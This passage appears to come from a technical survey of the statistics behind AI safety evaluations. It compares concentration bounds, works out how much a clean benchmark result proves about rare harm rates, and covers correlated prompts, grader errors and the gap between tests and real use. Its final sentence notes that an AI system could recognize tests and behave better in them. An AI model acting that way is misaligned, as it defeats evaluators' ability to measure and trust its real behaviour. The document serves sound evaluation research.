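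The normal approximation reaches a margin of 0.5 with only about 5,400 runs, but its coverage at that sample size is 75%. At 12,000 runs its coverage is still 85%, compared with 98% for Gaffke's method and more than 99% for Maurer's inequality.

The next table shows how the required number of runs changes with δ, with a higher cap, and when the limit on the variance or second moment is ten times too high. The last two columns use δ = 5%. The figures for Gaffke's method assume that the test contains the expected number of disasters.

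| Method | δ = 5% | δ = 0.1% | δ = 0.0001% | Cap of 10,000 | Moment limit ten times too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maurer, Catoni | 12,000 | 28,000 | 55,000 | 12,000 | 120,000 |
| Gaffke | 12,000 | 34,000 | 77,000 | 63,000 | 12,000 |
| Cantelli | 38,000 | 2 million | 2 billion | 38,000 | 380,000 |
| Maurer and Pontil | 42,000 | 87,000 | 166,000 | 230,000 | 42,000 |
| Median of means | 190,000 | 440,000 | 880,000 | 190,000 | 1.9 million |
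| Hoeffding | 6 million | 14 million | 28 million | 600 million | 6 million |

Reducing δ from 5% to one in a million multiplies most of these sample sizes by four to seven, but it multiplies Cantelli's by more than 50,000. Cantelli's inequality needs a fifth as many runs as the median of means at δ = 5%, but more than four times as many at δ = 0.1%.

The ranking also depends on how precisely the evaluator can bound the largest loss and the second moment. If the evaluator can't rule out a loss of 10,000, Maurer and Pontil's formula needs more runs than the median of means, which doesn't use a cap on losses. If losses can't exceed 1,000 but the evaluator's bound on the second moment is ten times too high, Gaffke's method needs one-tenth as many runs as Maurer's inequality.

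A less variable agent reduces some of the requirements more than others. If the loss of 1,000 were ten times as rare, an evaluator who knew the new second moment would need only 1,200 runs with Maurer's inequality, while Maurer and Pontil's formula would still require about 23,000. Even if every loss were zero, Maurer and Pontil's formula would require 17,000 runs, because one of its terms depends on the cap, and Gaffke's method would require about 6,000.

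### When the cap or the variance is wrong

Catoni's bound for the clean sample is only 0.10 if the evaluator assumes a σ of 1, and Gaffke's is only 0.32 if the evaluator assumes a cap of 100. Smaller errors in the assumed σ or cap can leave the bound above the true mean loss.

The table shows how low the assumed value can be before the clean-sample bound falls below 0.5195.

| Method | Assumed quantity | True value | Lowest value that still covers |
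|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Cap | 1,000 | 13 |
| Maurer and Pontil | Cap | 1,000 | 57 |
| Betting | Cap | 1,000 | 125 |
| Gaffke | Cap | 1,000 | 167 |
| Median of means, textbook margin | Standard deviation | 22.4 | 1.6 |
| Catoni | Standard deviation | 22.4 | 6.5 |
| Maurer | Second moment | 500 | 42 |
| Pinelis | Second moment | 500 | 75 |

Looser methods leave a larger margin for error, but an evaluator cannot rely on that margin because the lowest safe value depends on the true mean, which is unknown.

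A disaster during the test can reveal a wrong σ as well as a wrong cap. If σ were 1, a loss of 1,000 would occur at most about once in a million runs by Chebyshev's inequality, so seeing one in a test of 1,000 runs would be strong evidence that σ is larger. But most tests of that length contain no such loss, so they don't reveal the error.

Methods that estimate the variance along with the mean still require assumptions about the data. For example, the accuracy of the variance estimate in *Tuning free Catoni type joint robust estimation* (2025) depends on higher moments of the data, so the evaluator would have to assume limits on those moments in advance to get a usable bound.

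### What a clean result proves about harm rates

Many safety evaluations count harmful replies without scoring their severity. Kaur calculates how much a result with no harmful replies should change someone's belief about the harm rate. The calculation compares two hypotheses, a harm rate of p and a harm rate of half that. A model with the higher rate completes n independent prompts without harm with probability (1 − p)^n, and a model with the lower rate does so with probability (1 − p/2)^n. A clean result multiplies the odds in favor of the higher rate by

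((1 − p)/(1 − p/2))^n

For a harm rate of 1%, 138 clean prompts halve these odds and 458 divide them by ten. With 299 prompts, a model with this rate has less than a 5% chance of passing. The number of prompts required is roughly proportional to 1/p, where p is the harm rate.

Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the largest feasible benchmark. In a test of that size, a model with a harm rate of 1.4 × 10^(−5), or about 1 in 72,000, has a 25% chance of a clean result, and a model with half that rate has a 50% chance. A clean result therefore only halves the odds that a model has the higher rate rather than the lower one. For rarer harms, it changes the odds even less, however diverse the prompts are. Kaur concludes that developers should rely on other kinds of evidence for such harms instead of building larger benchmarks.

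How much the odds should change before release depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. The regulator should then require a clean result that divides those odds by 100. This takes 915 prompts at a harm rate of 1% and 92,097 at a rate of 0.01%.

Kaur's audit of eight test suites found that seven have at least 299 prompts, enough to detect a harm rate of 1%. None has the 2,995 needed to detect a rate of 0.1%. A model with a 0.1% harm rate would pass all 520 prompts in AdvBench 59% of the time, and all 313 in StrongREJECT 73% of the time. The audit uses only prompt counts and assumed harm rates, so it doesn't measure the quality of the suites. Two of the eight are not designed to elicit harmful replies. XSTest uses 250 safe prompts to measure excessive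 refusals, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions.

Showing that one model is safer than another takes more data than bounding the harm rate of either. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, an evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts per model, and the eight suites have only a 15% to 59% chance of detecting it. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that 2,000 runs per model typically contained no failures before or after training on secure examples, which was too little data to tell whether the training had helped.

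All of these figures are for harm rates, and limiting the mean loss takes more runs when harms can be severe. If 299 runs contain no harm, the harm rate is at most 1% with 95% confidence, but if a single loss can be as large as 1,000, the mean loss could still be as high as 10. If every harm had a loss of 1, the same runs would limit the mean loss to 0.01. Reaching that limit when losses can be as large as 1,000 takes about 300,000 clean runs. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which studies agents that carry out multi-step campaigns, also concludes that a clean result limits the risk only when combined with a model of how much loss failures cause.

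### What counts as one run

The formulas above require independent runs. Suppose an evaluator collects 1,000 replies by sampling ten replies to each of 100 prompts. The replies to one prompt give good information about that prompt but little about other prompts. With n prompts and K replies to each, the variance of the overall average is

(variance between prompts)/n + (average variance within a prompt)/(nK)

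*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that increasing K reduces only the second term. To compare several models on the same prompts, the paper recommends resampling each prompt together with all the models' replies to it. The same prompts tend to be hard for different models, and this shared difficulty partly cancels out of the comparison.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between prompts. In terms of ρ, the nK replies are worth about

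nK/(1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent ones. On a programming benchmark, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured correlations from 0.59 to 0.95, depending on the model. With those values, 1,000 replies to 100 prompts are worth only 105 to 158 independent replies. Even unlimited replies to one prompt would be worth no more than 1/ρ, which is between 1.05 and 1.7. The correlation for harmful replies may be different, so the evaluator has to measure it or assume a high value.

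Prompts written from a common template cause the same problem, which is also why ordinary intervals did poorly in Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of grouped questions. Kaur calculates that with 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1 within each template, a benchmark's effective sample size is about 29% of its number of prompts.

Kaur advises against putting this effective sample size into the Clopper-Pearson formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials. A simple alternative is to average the losses for each prompt and treat each average as one run. If the evaluator draws the prompts independently, these averages are independent too. They have the same mean as the individual losses, stay below the same cap and have a second moment of at most v, so the earlier bounds apply with n = 100. The amount that Maurer's inequality adds to the average rises from 1.73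 to 5.5. If none of the replies is harmful, the upper bound on the harm rate rises from 0.30% to 2.95%.

Published results sometimes mix counts of prompts with counts of responses. According to Kaur, Anthropic's report on Claude 2 stated that four of 328 prompts had produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. The company had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. The four cases give a two-sided 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. The harm rate per response, which is closer to what users experience, cannot be calculated from these figures.

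A skilled tester who sends 100 messages, choosing each one after reading the last reply, has also completed only one trial. To get a second trial, the evaluator has to restart the whole attempt, for example with a different tester who has not seen the first.

### Errors in scoring

The bounds also assume that each recorded loss is correct. Suppose a scorer detects harmful runs with probability r and wrongly flags harmless runs with probability f. If the true harm rate is p, the measured rate is

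r × p + f × (1 − p)

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, use this formula at Pinterest, where a language model labels samples of the content users see. If 0.1% of the content violates a policy, a false alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half the detections wrong. When false alarms are frequent enough to matter, the researchers estimate r and f from a validation set and calculate p as (measured rate − f)/(r − f).

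For an upper bound on harm, missed harms are more dangerous than false alarms, because they can push the bound below the truth.

Automatic graders can have high accuracy and still miss many harms. Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, compared a GPT-5 grader with human labels on 1,250 model responses, each rated for four kinds of harm. The grader was 93% accurate but detected only 48% of the harmful cases. It missed 76 harmful cases and wrongly flagged 233 harmless ones. Because harmful cases were rare, a grader that labeled everything safe would have been 97% accurate.

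If a scorer detected 48% of the harmful runs in the running example and raised no false alarms, a test of 1,000 runs would typically record about 10 harmful runs instead of 20. The 95% upper bound on the harm rate would be 1.7%, which is below the true 2%. An evaluator who knew the detection rate could divide the bound by 0.48 and report 3.5%.

Detection rates for the most severe harms are especially hard to measure. Only seven of the 1,250 responses had the highest severity, although the researchers had chosen prompts to cover all severity levels. Even if a grader detected all seven, the evaluator could be 95% confident only that the grader detects at least 65% of such cases.

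More runs do not correct a scoring error. If a scorer records half of the running example's disasters as harmless, the average recorded loss approaches 0.27 instead of the true mean of 0.52. In a test of more than about 48,000 runs, Maurer's bound would then typically be below the true mean, even if it were calculated with the correct second moment. False alarms can also distort the average, since wrongly recording a loss of 1,000 in one of every 1,000 harmless runs adds about 1 to it, nearly twice the true mean.

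Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how to account for uncertainty about the scorer when testing whether a failure rate is below a limit. They first calculate how often the scorer would flag replies from a model whose failure rate is exactly at the limit. They then set the test's threshold below that rate to allow for sampling error in the test and in the estimates of r and f, which come from a smaller set of replies that people labeled.

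Suppose the limit is 1%, and the scorer detects 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. It would flag 2.88% of the replies from a model at the limit. With 10,000 scored replies and human labels for 100 harmful and 900 harmless ones, the formula lowers the threshold from 2.88% to about 2.07%, mostly because the false alarm rate is uncertain. A model that never does harm would still have 2% of its replies flagged, so its chance of passing would be only slightly above 50%.

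Feng and colleagues say their method controls the error rate in finite samples, but its threshold uses the normal approximation with estimated variances. If the labeled set contains no scoring errors, the formula treats the scorer as perfect. The same flaw gives the normal bound zero width when no run is harmful. Their main illustration uses a failure limit of 25%, where this matters much less than for rare harms.

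Human labels also contain errors. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) notes that evaluators who treat them as the truth measure how well the scorer agrees with people, not how often it is right. Asking the scorer the same question repeatedly helps little. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item by a language model were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings, because the model tended to repeat its mistakes.

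### Differences between testing and use

Even with independent runs and perfect scoring, a bound applies only to the mix of tasks in the test. If the tasks that lead to disasters are ten times as common in use as in the test, the running example's mean loss rises from 0.52 to about 5.0. That is higher than the clean sample's Gaffke bound of 3.01 and all of its bounds based on a known variance or second moment, except the median of means with its textbook margin.

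Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries from the LMSYS-Chat-1M collection. On two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This comparison covers only ordinary use. Benchmarks of harmful requests may resemble real attacks more closely, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to test this.

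If no kind of task is more than w times as common in real use as in the test, the mean loss in use is at most w times the mean loss in the test, because losses cannot be negative. An evaluator can therefore multiply a bound from the test by w to get a bound for real use. With w = 10, Gaffke's bound for the clean sample becomes 30.1. The evaluator needs evidence for w, such as usage logs, and no finite w works if people use the system for tasks that the test leaves out.

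Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates come from fixed sets of prompts, chosen partly because harmful replies to them were common enough to check. They suggest modeling the distribution of ordinary users' requests and estimating harm rates under it. This would not correct for an AI system that recognizes tests and behaves better in them, and neither would a limit on how much the test tasks differ from real ones.
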